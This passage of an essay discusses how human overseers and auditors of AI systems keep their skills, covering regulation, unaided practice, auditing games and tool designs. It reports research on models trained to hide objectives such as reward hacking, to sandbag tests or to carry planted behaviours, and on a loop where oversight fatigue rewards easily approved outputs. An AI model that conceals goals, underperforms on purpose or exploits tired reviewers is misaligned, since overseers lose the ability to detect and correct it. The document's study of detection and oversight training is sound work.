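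A new model doesn't make all the old skills obsolete. The ten-minute limit became a fault only when a slower model arrived, but the reviewer found it the old way, by reading the raw record and asking why a run had ended. Skills like this, or judging whether two scores really differ, probably stay useful through many generations of models. The critic's advice to spend the time on the new system is better for learning how a particular model tends to fail, since that knowledge doesn't carry over to later models.

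### What the law asks of overseers and auditors

The main rules on competence in AI oversight are newer than those for reactor operators and much less specific.

| Rule | Whose competence it concerns | What it asks for | Proof of unaided skill | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff who operate and use AI systems | Measures to support their AI literacy | No | No |
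| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Systems that people can oversee; overseers with competence, training and authority | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The outside auditor | "Demonstrated competence" | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | The audit team as a whole | The knowledge, skills and abilities the audit needs | No, though the state may add standards | No, though the state may add standards |
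| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors who certify AI management systems | Technical competence and demonstrated knowledge | Unclear | Unclear |

The European Union weakened Article 4 of the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Even the old version would not have required skill at working without AI, because the Act defines literacy as what people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks.

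Articles 14 and 26 are more relevant. As Gan and Gan describe them, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems and remain aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither specifies how people should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could work competently while an automated component is unavailable. The World Economic Forum article similarly criticises Articles 4 and 14 for assuming a stable relationship between human competence and what machines can do. For many systems, the high-risk rules will not apply until 2027 or 2028, because the July amendments moved the deadlines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

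These articles also don't cover many of the people who evaluate advanced models. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Articles 14 and 26 apply to people who oversee a high-risk system in use, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, rather than a developer's staff who test an unreleased model. Article 4 might still apply to those staff as users of an AI checker, but it requires very little.

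Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring outside audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from 2028 developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue is above $500 million. The auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. An audit firm could apparently satisfy that part by having hired such experts in the past, even if they haven't kept up their skills.

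The audit report must name the people involved and describe their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. Readers will know who did the work, but not how many faults those people would usually find. An opinion column in The Korea Times (2026) argues that the law leaves open who will perform the audits. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool of candidates, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

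The Illinois law could make unaided skill more important, because it lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. Auditors might then be unable to use their own AI tools on the material, although the law doesn't appear to prohibit those tools. In that case, if a firm's staff always work with a checker, the audit would be the first test of how well they work without it.

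California's law creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before they can audit compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029. They must list their certifications and, if they make claims about the accuracy of their methods, explain the basis for those claims. The people on an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary skills. This is sensible, since few individuals have all of them, but the law provides no way to find out whether a skill is missing.

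An oversight team's headcount is a poor guide to how much expert judgment it has. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%. Each area chair therefore had more papers to handle, even though there were more reviewers per paper. An audit team could similarly have many people who can run tests and only one who can judge how serious a result is.

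The California law has only one rule about an individual's recent work. It bars a firm from assigning someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the audited company and was materially involved in the subject of the audit. This protects independence, but it also excludes some of the people with the most recent practical knowledge of the system.

CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion law, SB 813, on how independent organisations may assess AI systems. In an analysis written before it passed, the California State Assembly described a commission that would set standards for these assessments, with criteria such as a system's safety, reliability and security. Those criteria don't specify how well auditors must be able to examine a system.

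Professional standards leave a similar gap. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify an organisation's system for managing AI, and ISO (2025) says that their auditors need specialised knowledge. The final draft's contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes clauses on technical competence and on demonstrating auditors' knowledge, but the headings don't show whether auditors must have practised recently or worked without AI tools. The standard also covers only the certification of management systems, and an organisation with well-run procedures can still produce a flawed evaluation. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, an accountancy body, calls the standard helpful in its article *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, but notes that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists.

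The American audit laws borrow more from accountancy than from aviation. According to the Korea Times column, Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and California treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's rules. Accountancy is the better model in one respect, because financial auditors already expect that the party they examine may mislead them. It is less help with lost skill, because an accountancy licence doesn't show that its holder can find a fault in a harness.

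Legislators had good reason not to set minimum hours, because little evidence supports any particular number. That lack of evidence is a weaker reason not to test auditors, because a test could show directly whether they find known faults. California's agency can add competence standards by regulation, so it could require such a test without a new law. Illinois requires its first audits from 2028, a year before California's register takes effect, but its law does not require those auditors to show that they can find a fault unaided.

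## What practice without AI tools has been proposed, and does it work?

Reviewers who are expected to find faults unaided need practice, whether or not the law requires them to be tested. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities overseers need. They propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, alternate between assisted and unassisted versions of it, and retrain periodically. Their position paper does not test these proposals. The closest evidence comes from pilots, doctors and programmers, and in one case from AI systems doing an investigator's job.

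| Method | Skill it exercises most | Feedback | Main cost | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real work with the tool off | The whole review | Weak, unless someone checks the result | Slower reviews | Pilots with more recent manual practice flew more accurately |
| Rotation between assisted and unassisted work | The whole review | Weak, for the same reason | Slower reviews and more scheduling | Doctors who alternated declined in one study and not in another |
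| Reading random transcripts before any summary | Telling odd transcripts from ordinary ones | Comparison with the summary | An hour or two per evaluation | AI investigators explored less after reading summaries |
| Reproducing a known result | Writing and debugging test code | Strong | One or two days | Trainees' ratings of themselves |
| Exercises with a known answer | Searching and diagnosis | Strong | Hours to weeks, plus preparation | Games built to test methods rather than train people |
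| Pairing juniors with experts | Judging severity | Immediate, but only as good as the expert | The expert's time | Interviews and opinion |
| Supervised return after a gap | Whatever has faded | From the supervisor | Two people on one job | A rule for reactor operators |

### Real work with the tool off

Some engineers at Anthropic already practise without AI tools. One said that they occasionally don't ask Claude about a problem even when they know it could solve it, because this "helps me keep myself sharp". Nobody tested whether this practice keeps them sharp. Ebbatson found that pilots with more recent manual practice flew more steadily, which is better evidence that such practice works, though not proof.

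People who choose their own practice may pick tasks they enjoy over tasks they need to practise. One Anthropic engineer was less likely to use Claude the more a task excited them, and survey respondents said that, on average, they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude's help. Reading a hundred ordinary transcripts is dull, so reviewers would probably practise writing test code instead. A manager could avoid this by picking an evaluation at random and asking someone to do every step of the review by hand.

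In live work the correct answers aren't known in advance, but a reviewer can get some feedback by recording her verdict before she switches the checker on, then looking into every disagreement. Suppose she lists six problems and the checker lists eight, with four in common. A colleague then settles the six disputed problems, and the reviewer learns which of her two were false alarms and which of the checker's four were real problems she missed. She still learns nothing about faults that she and the checker both missed. Running the checker afterwards also reduces the risk that a practice session lets a serious fault through.

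Under rotation, people alternate on a schedule between working with and without AI tools. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to counter both fatigue and the habit of deferring to an AI agent's judgement. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies come closest to testing it, because their doctors alternated between working with and without an AI detector. But their results conflict, and neither study included doctors who always had the detector, so neither can show whether alternating protected the doctors' skills.

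Reviewers should probably rotate by whole evaluations rather than by days of the week, so that nobody has to take over a case halfway through.

### Reading transcripts before the summary

In a less demanding exercise, the reviewer draws 20 transcripts at random from a new evaluation, reads them in full, and writes down what looks ordinary and what looks odd before opening the summary and the checker's flags. This exercises the ability used to pick out nine truncated runs among 78 failures in the opening example. A random 20 of those 78 would include at least one truncated run 94% of the time, and at least two, which the reviewer would need to suspect a pattern, 73% of the time.

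The same sample is nearly useless for finding rare faults. If a fault affects one transcript in a thousand, a sample of 20 will include it only 2% of the time. The reviewer would still learn what a normal run looks like, which she needs to judge the cases that the checker flags.

An experiment with AI investigators suggests why it may help to investigate a model before reading a summary. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to question other models and identify each one's hidden behaviour, with ten guesses per investigation. It succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9% when it could also read summaries of transcripts from an automated auditing tool.

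Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that didn't, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. This made some behaviours easier to recognise but others harder. In 41 of 64 attempts, they recognised a model that gave in to users who were wrong, up from 17 without the summaries. But they recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60.

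The drop may reflect these particular summaries more than summaries in general, because the auditing tool's standard scenarios mostly concerned sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't compare investigators who looked for themselves first with those who read the summary first. A human reviewer could easily be distracted in the same way, but might be better at ignoring the summary.

### Reproducing a known result

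ARENA, a London training programme for people who want to do technical AI safety work, relies heavily on having students reproduce published research. Its founder describes the latest exercises in McDougall (2026), *New ARENA material*. Each set takes one or two days, and in most of them students rebuild a published experiment step by step. In one set, they build a small version of an automated auditing tool from scratch. The exercises include tests that students can use to check whether each piece of their code works correctly.

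In another exercise, students try to work out why an experiment failed. This is closer to a reviewer's job than a successful replication is, since reviewers seldom write a harness but often have to explain a strange result. A team could adapt the exercise by having someone recompute the score of an old evaluation from the raw logs. The team should hide the original score until that person has finished, because they may otherwise stop looking for errors once their number matches.

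McDougall lists reliability among the advantages of his material, because students don't lose time to broken imports and outdated libraries. Yet Shen and Tamkin's programmers seemed to learn from resolving errors on their own. Both can be right if people learn more from some errors than from others. A reviewer learns little about evaluations from installing the right version of a library, but a lot from tracing a wrong score to its cause. A trainer should therefore fix installation problems beforehand and leave scoring errors for the reviewer to trace.

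The evidence that such courses work is students' ratings of their own progress. ARENA surveyed the 29 participants in its programme of January and February 2026. After a week on evaluations, their average confidence rose from 4.5 to 7.9 out of 10 in evaluating language models and from 6.4 to 9.3 in designing evaluations. ARENA asked them afterwards how well they had judged their knowledge at the start, and roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated it, underestimated it and got it right.

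Participants probably learned a good deal, since they spent the week building evaluations with teachers at hand. But the survey doesn't show how much, because people who have just enjoyed a course may overrate what they learned. The participants were also acquiring a skill, and an experienced reviewer who repeats such exercises to maintain a skill might gain much less.

### Auditing games

Pilots practise in simulators on failures their instructors have chosen. The closest equivalent in AI oversight is the auditing game, in which one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

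Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game for a paper it published in March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or pursuing a high score by exploiting flaws in how training scores answers. Anthropic had trained the model to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, and three found the objective.

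The game had no innocent models, so a team couldn't lose by accusing one. A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), included some. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could recognise models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on at least one test. The others were innocent, but the red team could make them look suspicious.

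A blue team of the same size had to estimate the probability that each model was hiding its abilities on each test, and submit a report with its evidence. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every model that was hiding its abilities and at most 50% to every model that wasn't, with evidence the referee could follow.

The two teams first played a practice game with simpler models. The blue team had 40 person-hours and did fairly well, though it missed one model that was hiding its abilities. It learned its results afterwards. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal workings, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three sound models, and the only model it was confident was fit for release was hiding its abilities. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain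 the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right about a fifth of the time, so these scores are no better than guessing. They also come from one team working on five models, so they are weak evidence of how other auditors would do.

### What the games offer as training

Taylor and colleagues built their game to test detection methods, and nobody measured whether playing it made the blue team better auditors. But it gave the players a clear account of their mistakes, which real audits rarely do. After the game, the researchers worked out that the team would probably have caught the second guilty model and cleared one of the sound ones if it had found time to try its best method on them. An auditor could use that lesson to plan her next audit.

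The practice game may also have taught the team to rely too heavily on reading transcripts and questioning the models. Those two methods mostly worked on the simple models, and Taylor and colleagues blame the later defeat on overreliance on them. The team might have relied on them anyway, but training people only on easy cases risks teaching them to trust methods that fail on hard ones.

Three changes would make such a game better practice for unaided work. First, a trainer would have to switch off the AI tools. The blue team read some transcripts itself, but it also used AI tools to summarise and compare them. Second, the scoring should reward honest probabilities. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its confidence, and a rule that requires 90% confidence gives players a reason to do so. Third, the game should be shorter. The final game took 240 person-hours for the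 blue team alone, whereas the practice game would take a team of five one day. FAR.AI also hosts a demonstration that anyone can play online.

### Collections of models with planted behaviours

Planting a behaviour in a model takes work, so ready-made collections could make these games much easier to run. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent uncovered seven of ten behaviours the company had planted in test models. *AuditBench* is larger and free to download, with 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways.

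The behaviours range from obvious to subtle. Models that flatter users or promote themselves do so in ordinary conversation, and the AI investigator usually noticed. Using chat alone, it rarely caught a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The training method also affected how hard a model was to investigate. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest. An instructor could use these results to arrange exercises from easy to hard, though people may not find the same models difficult.

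The collection will quickly stop being useful for people to practise on. Sheshadri and colleagues say they used AI investigators partly because human players can't repeat a game once they know the answer. They also published a list of all 14 behaviours, so anyone who has read it only has to pick the description that fits. But they also released the software that made the models, and a trainer with enough computing power could use it to plant a behaviour that isn't on the list.

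Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that arise by accident in training. A bigger limitation for many reviewers is that all these exercises involve a faulty model. None would teach a reviewer to notice, for example, that the evaluation harness cuts runs off after ten minutes. To learn that, she needs to practise on faulty evaluations, which an oversight team can collect by saving the logs and code each time it discovers a mistake. The team should also include sound evaluations, because a reviewer who knows that every case contains a fault will learn to report faults that aren't there.

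### Repetition, feedback and spacing

Deliberate practice means repeated exercises that target a particular weakness and give feedback each time. Live reviews provide plenty of repetition but little feedback, and a large auditing game does the reverse. Short practice cases can provide both. A reviewer might get a set of logs and half an hour to decide whether the reported score is sound, then see the answer and move on to the next case. If she keeps missing errors in how a harness records failures, her next few cases can focus on those errors.

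Vlasblom and colleagues' review gives fairly good evidence, mostly from medicine, that practice of some kind preserves skill. Donovan and Radosevich's results on spacing out practice suggest that a team with four hours a month for practice would do better to work on cases for an hour each week than for four hours in one afternoon.

It is much less certain that practising on planted faults helps people find real ones. Casner's pilots seemed to gain nothing from their training on puzzling failures, and reviewers who work through the same dozen cases may not gain much either. An employer could find out by giving a random half of its reviewers an hour of cases each week for three months while the rest worked as usual, then testing everyone on kinds of fault that the cases did not include. A small team would have to pool its results with other teams, since a test of five people could detect only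 a very large effect.

### Pairing, and returning after a gap

Judging how serious a fault is may be the hardest skill to teach with prepared cases, because it depends on knowing what similar faults led to in the past. Juniors have usually learned this from senior colleagues, and AI tools may be reducing conversations between them. One Anthropic employee asked Claude 80 to 90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior people asked them fewer questions, but thought the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their team worked together.

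In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara is more pessimistic. He argues that the tools that speed up senior engineers can harm younger workers, who benefit from working alongside experts. His argument is compatible with the engineer's remark, because a junior worker who gets quick answers to her questions may still never hear about the problems she didn't know to ask about.

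Pairing juniors with experts would restore some of this contact. The junior reviews a case without AI and writes down her verdict, then the expert works through the same case aloud. If the junior only watched, she would not learn which signs she would have missed. The expert gets an hour of unaided practice, which partly makes up for the time pairing takes. ARENA has its participants program in pairs, and some said they had learned a lot from each other, but both members of each pair were students. Experts can pass on their blind spots, so juniors should change partners from time to time.

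A reviewer who has been away for a year, or has used the checker on every case for a year, could work under supervision at first. The clearest existing model is the US rule for reactor operators, which requires 40 hours of supervised duties after a lapse. There is no evidence that 40 hours is the right amount for reviewers, and a supervisor could instead decide when to end supervision based on the reviewer's results.

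She might begin with a few unaided cases that have known answers, to show which skills have faded. She would then review live evaluations that a colleague also reviews independently. She would work alone again once their verdicts had agreed on several in a row, including at least one with a serious fault. This may take only a week or two, but if she isn't improving by then, she probably needs the full training. She will also have to learn how the newest models fail.

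### What training courses allow

Courses disagree about how much AI help students should have, and some have recently changed their rules. ARENA used to advise students to do its exercises without GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, because they needed to understand details such as the exact calculations inside a model. McDougall thinks this is still partly true, but he now leans towards recommending that more students use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

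A university software engineering course has tightened its restrictions on AI tools. In August 2025, its *Policy on use of AI* (2025) forbade students to generate code with AI in certain assignments. It allowed tools that complete a line or two, because these saved typing without much effect on learning, and it let students use chatbots to look things up. By May 2026, the *Policy on use of AI* (2026) had banned both line completion and chatbots that answer questions in those assignments.

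Both may be right for their own students. Many of ARENA's participants are experienced engineers or researchers who want to cover a wide field in five weeks, while the university has to make sure its students can program at all. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked their assistant only about ideas scored well, which favours the course's older, looser rule on chatbots. A total ban is easier to enforce, though some people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies broke one.

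An oversight team could choose some exercises for unaided practice, run them on a computer with no AI tools installed, and allow AI in all its other training. McDougall advises picking the worthwhile exercises, but beginners may not know which ones those are, so a senior reviewer should choose for them.

### An illustrative month for a team of five

The schedule below combines these methods for an imaginary team of two senior and three junior reviewers. The hours are guesses, and no study has tested this combination.

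| When | What the team does | Who | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Read random transcripts from the current evaluation for an hour before opening any summary | All five | 20 |
| Week 1 | Review one live evaluation with the checker off, then switch it on and settle the disagreements | One senior and one junior | 16 |
| Week 2 | Recompute an old score from the raw logs without seeing the original result | Two of the others | 8 |
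| Week 3 | Work through short cases with known answers, some faulty and some sound | Four reviewers; the fifth prepares the cases | 24 |
| Week 4 | Discuss what each person missed and choose next month's types of fault | All five | 5 |

This comes to 73 hours a month, or about 9% of the team's working time if each person works 160 hours. It adds less than that to the team's workload, because 36 of those hours go into evaluations that the team has to review anyway. The junior in the week 1 pair records her verdict first, as in any other pairing. The three juniors take turns, one each month, so each does an unaided live review once a quarter, and the two seniors alternate.

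The person who prepares the cases can't also solve them, so that job rotates as well. Preparing cases is also useful practice, because it requires thinking about how an evaluation could go wrong without anyone noticing. If a release takes up most of the month, the team could drop the recomputed score and shorten the cases, but keep the weekly reading, which takes little time and helps with the release.

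## Can AI tools be used in ways that preserve skill?

The team in that imaginary schedule still does about 90% of its work with AI tools on. How reviewers use the tools in those hours may matter as much for their skill as the practice sessions do. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people thinking while they use a tool on crowd workers, doctors, school pupils and students, but not on oversight staff. Most of these experiments measured whether people made better decisions with the tool, and only a few measured what people could do afterwards without it.

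### Four designs on one transcript

The checker might label a failed run from a computer-security evaluation "model gave up" when the harness had dropped the network connection halfway through and the model stopped because its commands no longer worked. A reviewer who sees the label first may glance at the last few lines, see the model stopping, and approve the label. Each of these designs is meant to prevent that.

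| Design | What she does with this transcript | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Writes down why the run failed and how sure she is, then opens the label | She writes something careless to get to the label |
| Delayed or optional label | Reads the transcript, then decides when to open the label, or whether to | She opens it immediately |
| Question before approval | Sees the label, but can't approve it until she has pointed to the evidence that the model gave up | She points to the last line, where the model stopped |
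| Explanation instead of a verdict | Asks the tool what the harness records when a connection drops, then works out the cause herself | She has to suspect the connection before she thinks of asking |

A reviewer who records her own verdict first has to make the whole diagnosis, while one who answers a question before approving an existing diagnosis only has to check it. Recording a verdict first should therefore give reviewers more practice, but it also takes longer. A team could require it for a random sample of transcripts and use questions for the rest.

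### Forced reflection and wrong advice

The first three designs are cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think at the moment they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants viewed photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

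Each person worked under two of the experiment's conditions. In some conditions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forced-reflection conditions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
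|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, forced reflection undid some of the harm, but people still did much better with no AI. The three versions of forced reflection produced similar results, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording a verdict over a 30-second wait.

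Forced reflection barely changed overall accuracy because it made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. They lost most of what they gained on wrong advice by doing worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forced reflection and 72% without it.

This trade-off gets worse as a tool improves. If the same percentages applied to a checker that was right about 95% of transcripts, then in every 1,000 judgements forced reflection would correct about 10 and make nearly 50 wrong. It would be worthwhile only if missing a fault were about five times as harmful as wrongly overruling the checker. That may well be true in a safety evaluation, and an experienced reviewer would probably reject less good advice than a crowd worker does. But using forced reflection on every formatting check will probably do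 more harm than good.

People also tended to prefer the designs that protected them least. Participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Overall, participants rated the forced-reflection versions as more complex, though the average difference in how much they wanted to use them (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others, at least when they had to choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. On the simpler choice in the table, the two groups gained about equally.

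The unpopularity matters because reviewers who dislike a step will look for ways to avoid it. In workshops on checking an AI's marking, Faas and colleagues found that people felt better about making sure borderline answers got a fair mark than about checking every answer. Reviewers might accept forced reflection more readily on transcripts where the right label is uncertain, though a team would still need the random sample to catch cases that look clear but aren't.

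### Whose opinion comes first

Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's doesn't always produce the best decision. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards.

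The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. This may be because the AI's advice was usually good. It averaged 87% on its own, so doctors who stuck to their first ideas would often have been rejecting better ones.

Everett's team mostly shows what happens when the AI is right, while Buçinca's looked closely at what happens when it is wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs her own judgement. Verdict-first review therefore still makes sense for faults that the checker is known to miss or that are new to it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend it and point out that it leaves a record for later audits.

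The trial also found that when doctors answered first and then pasted their answers into the AI system, it tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% of the others. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI was anchoring on the doctor's input. A reviewer who gives the checker her verdict may likewise get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent support. She can easily avoid this by withholding her verdict until the checker has recorded its flags.

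Neither experiment tested whether people got better or worse at working alone. The order that gives the best diagnosis today could be worse for a doctor's skill over ten years, or the order could make no difference to skill.

### What pupils could do afterwards

The best evidence on people's skill after an AI tool is taken away comes from a study of school pupils. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave two kinds of AI help to nearly 1,000 pupils learning mathematics, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help.

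The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. One group practised with books and notes only, and another used an open chatbot based on GPT-4. The third used a guided tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints rather than answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils often make.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
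|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no significant difference) |

The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores without lowering exam scores, but pupils who used it learned no more than those who used books. The tutored pupils thought they had done better in the exam, and pupils who used the open chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

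When Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot for answers, it was right only 51% of the time, but its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not clearly lower pupils' scores on the matching exam problem. The researchers therefore think that pupils learned less mainly because they asked for solutions instead of working them out. The guided tutor differed from the chatbot both in giving hints and in having the solution, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

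A team couldn't copy this tutor for live reviews, because nobody can give it the correct answer while an evaluation is still under review. But a trainer could build one around an old evaluation with a known fault. The exam tested pupils who were still learning, straight after they practised, so it is evidence about never-skilling and doesn't show whether hints would help an experienced reviewer keep a skill for years.

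### Building the thinking into the tool

Programming researchers have looked for ways to make learners think about AI-written code. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven techniques in a study of 82 novices. These included retyping the code, putting scrambled lines in order and finding errors that the AI had inserted. The researchers then improved the two most promising techniques and tested them on 42 more novices.

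In the most effective technique, the AI asked the learner what had to happen at each step before it revealed the matching line of code. Learners who used it judged their own ability to write similar code without AI more accurately than those who received the code and an explanation, without finding the work more demanding. A similar tool for the transcript with the dropped connection would ask the reviewer what the model was trying to do and what response she expected before showing its own notes, so she would probably notice when the responses stopped.

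Kazemitabaar and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on nutrition decisions, in which people learned more when an AI gave them explanations without recommending an answer, so that they had to draw the conclusion themselves. These experiments are the most direct support for asking a tool for explanations instead of finished work. They also fit Shen and Tamkin's study, in which programmers who asked their assistant only about ideas had better quiz scores.

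Later studies suggest that such benefits are real but small. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested people some time after they had practised mathematics. Requiring three correct answers in a row didn't improve later results by itself. Adding an AI tutor to that routine may have helped, but the gain was only marginally significant and appeared mostly on material people had already practised. Just giving people correct answers may not help at all. In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) discuss a study in which medical students gained nothing from AI answers that experts had verified.

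Workers can sometimes learn from a tool that gives them finished suggestions. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant proposed replies during live chats. The agents resolved 15% more issues an hour with the assistant, and they seemed to keep some of that improvement when it was down. They may have learned which suggestions worked by seeing how each customer reacted, but a reviewer who approves an AI's label rarely gets that kind of feedback.

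### A teaching method from medicine

A supervisor can supply some of the missing feedback by asking questions. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) proposes a method for doing this called DEFT-AI, named after its steps: diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on using AI. The paper cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model.

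*Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the article, describes each step. The teacher begins by asking how the learner reached a diagnosis, what she asked the AI, and whether its answer replaced her reasoning or added to it. They then discuss the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and what the learner knows about the tool's limits. The teacher may also ask her to present a case without AI to see how much she depends on it. Then the learner reflects on what she missed, and the teacher gives her feedback and advice on using the tool next time.

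This advice distinguishes two styles of working. "Centaurs" give parts of a task to the AI and make the critical decisions themselves, while "cyborgs" work with the AI throughout and refine its output as they go. The advice is to use the centaur style for risky or uncertain work and the cyborg style for well-defined work with little at stake. In an evaluation, a reviewer might write code for a chart with an AI tool but decide alone whether a run was valid.

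A senior reviewer could have the same conversation about the transcript with the dropped connection. She would ask the junior what he thought before he opened the label, which lines support "model gave up", and what he would expect to see if the harness had failed instead. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for medical teachers, adds a useful question for the feedback step: where did the learner and the AI disagree, and which one was right?

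Abdulnour and colleagues wrote a review article and did not test the method in a trial. According to Medical Brief, the review draws on more than 70 earlier publications, so it is well informed, but it doesn't show that the method preserves skill. The method's main weakness is that the conversation takes place after the learner has used the AI. A junior who accepted the AI's label can invent a convincing reason for it afterwards, without meaning to deceive anyone. If the junior had recorded a verdict before using the AI, the supervisor could compare it with the later explanation.

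### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is much more fundamental than a missing question on a screen, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that developers can't test every sequence of actions an AI agent might take, so people have to supervise agents while the agents are working. Supervision requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill at the underlying task, and in their view prolonged use of the agent weakens all three. They cite experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

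Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings and judge them by how rarely users object. An alert overseer might reject a vague plan, but a tired one may approve it because it reads well. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers then have even less reason to look closely, and their next approvals are worse.

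The same could happen if a developer retrains a checker on reviewers' decisions. Suppose the checker raises 100 flags, 30 of them for real faults. A rested reviewer confirms 28 of the real faults, but a tired one confirms only 15. A checker retrained on the tired reviewer's decisions will learn to treat half of the real faults as false alarms. The paper calls the loop "potential" and gives no measured example. A developer could test for it by having a second, rested reviewer recheck a sample of the decisions before using them for training.

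The paper groups its remedies into six kinds. The last column of the table gives a likely weakness of each.

| Kind of remedy | Examples | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view first; answering a question about the evidence | A tired person can do both carelessly |
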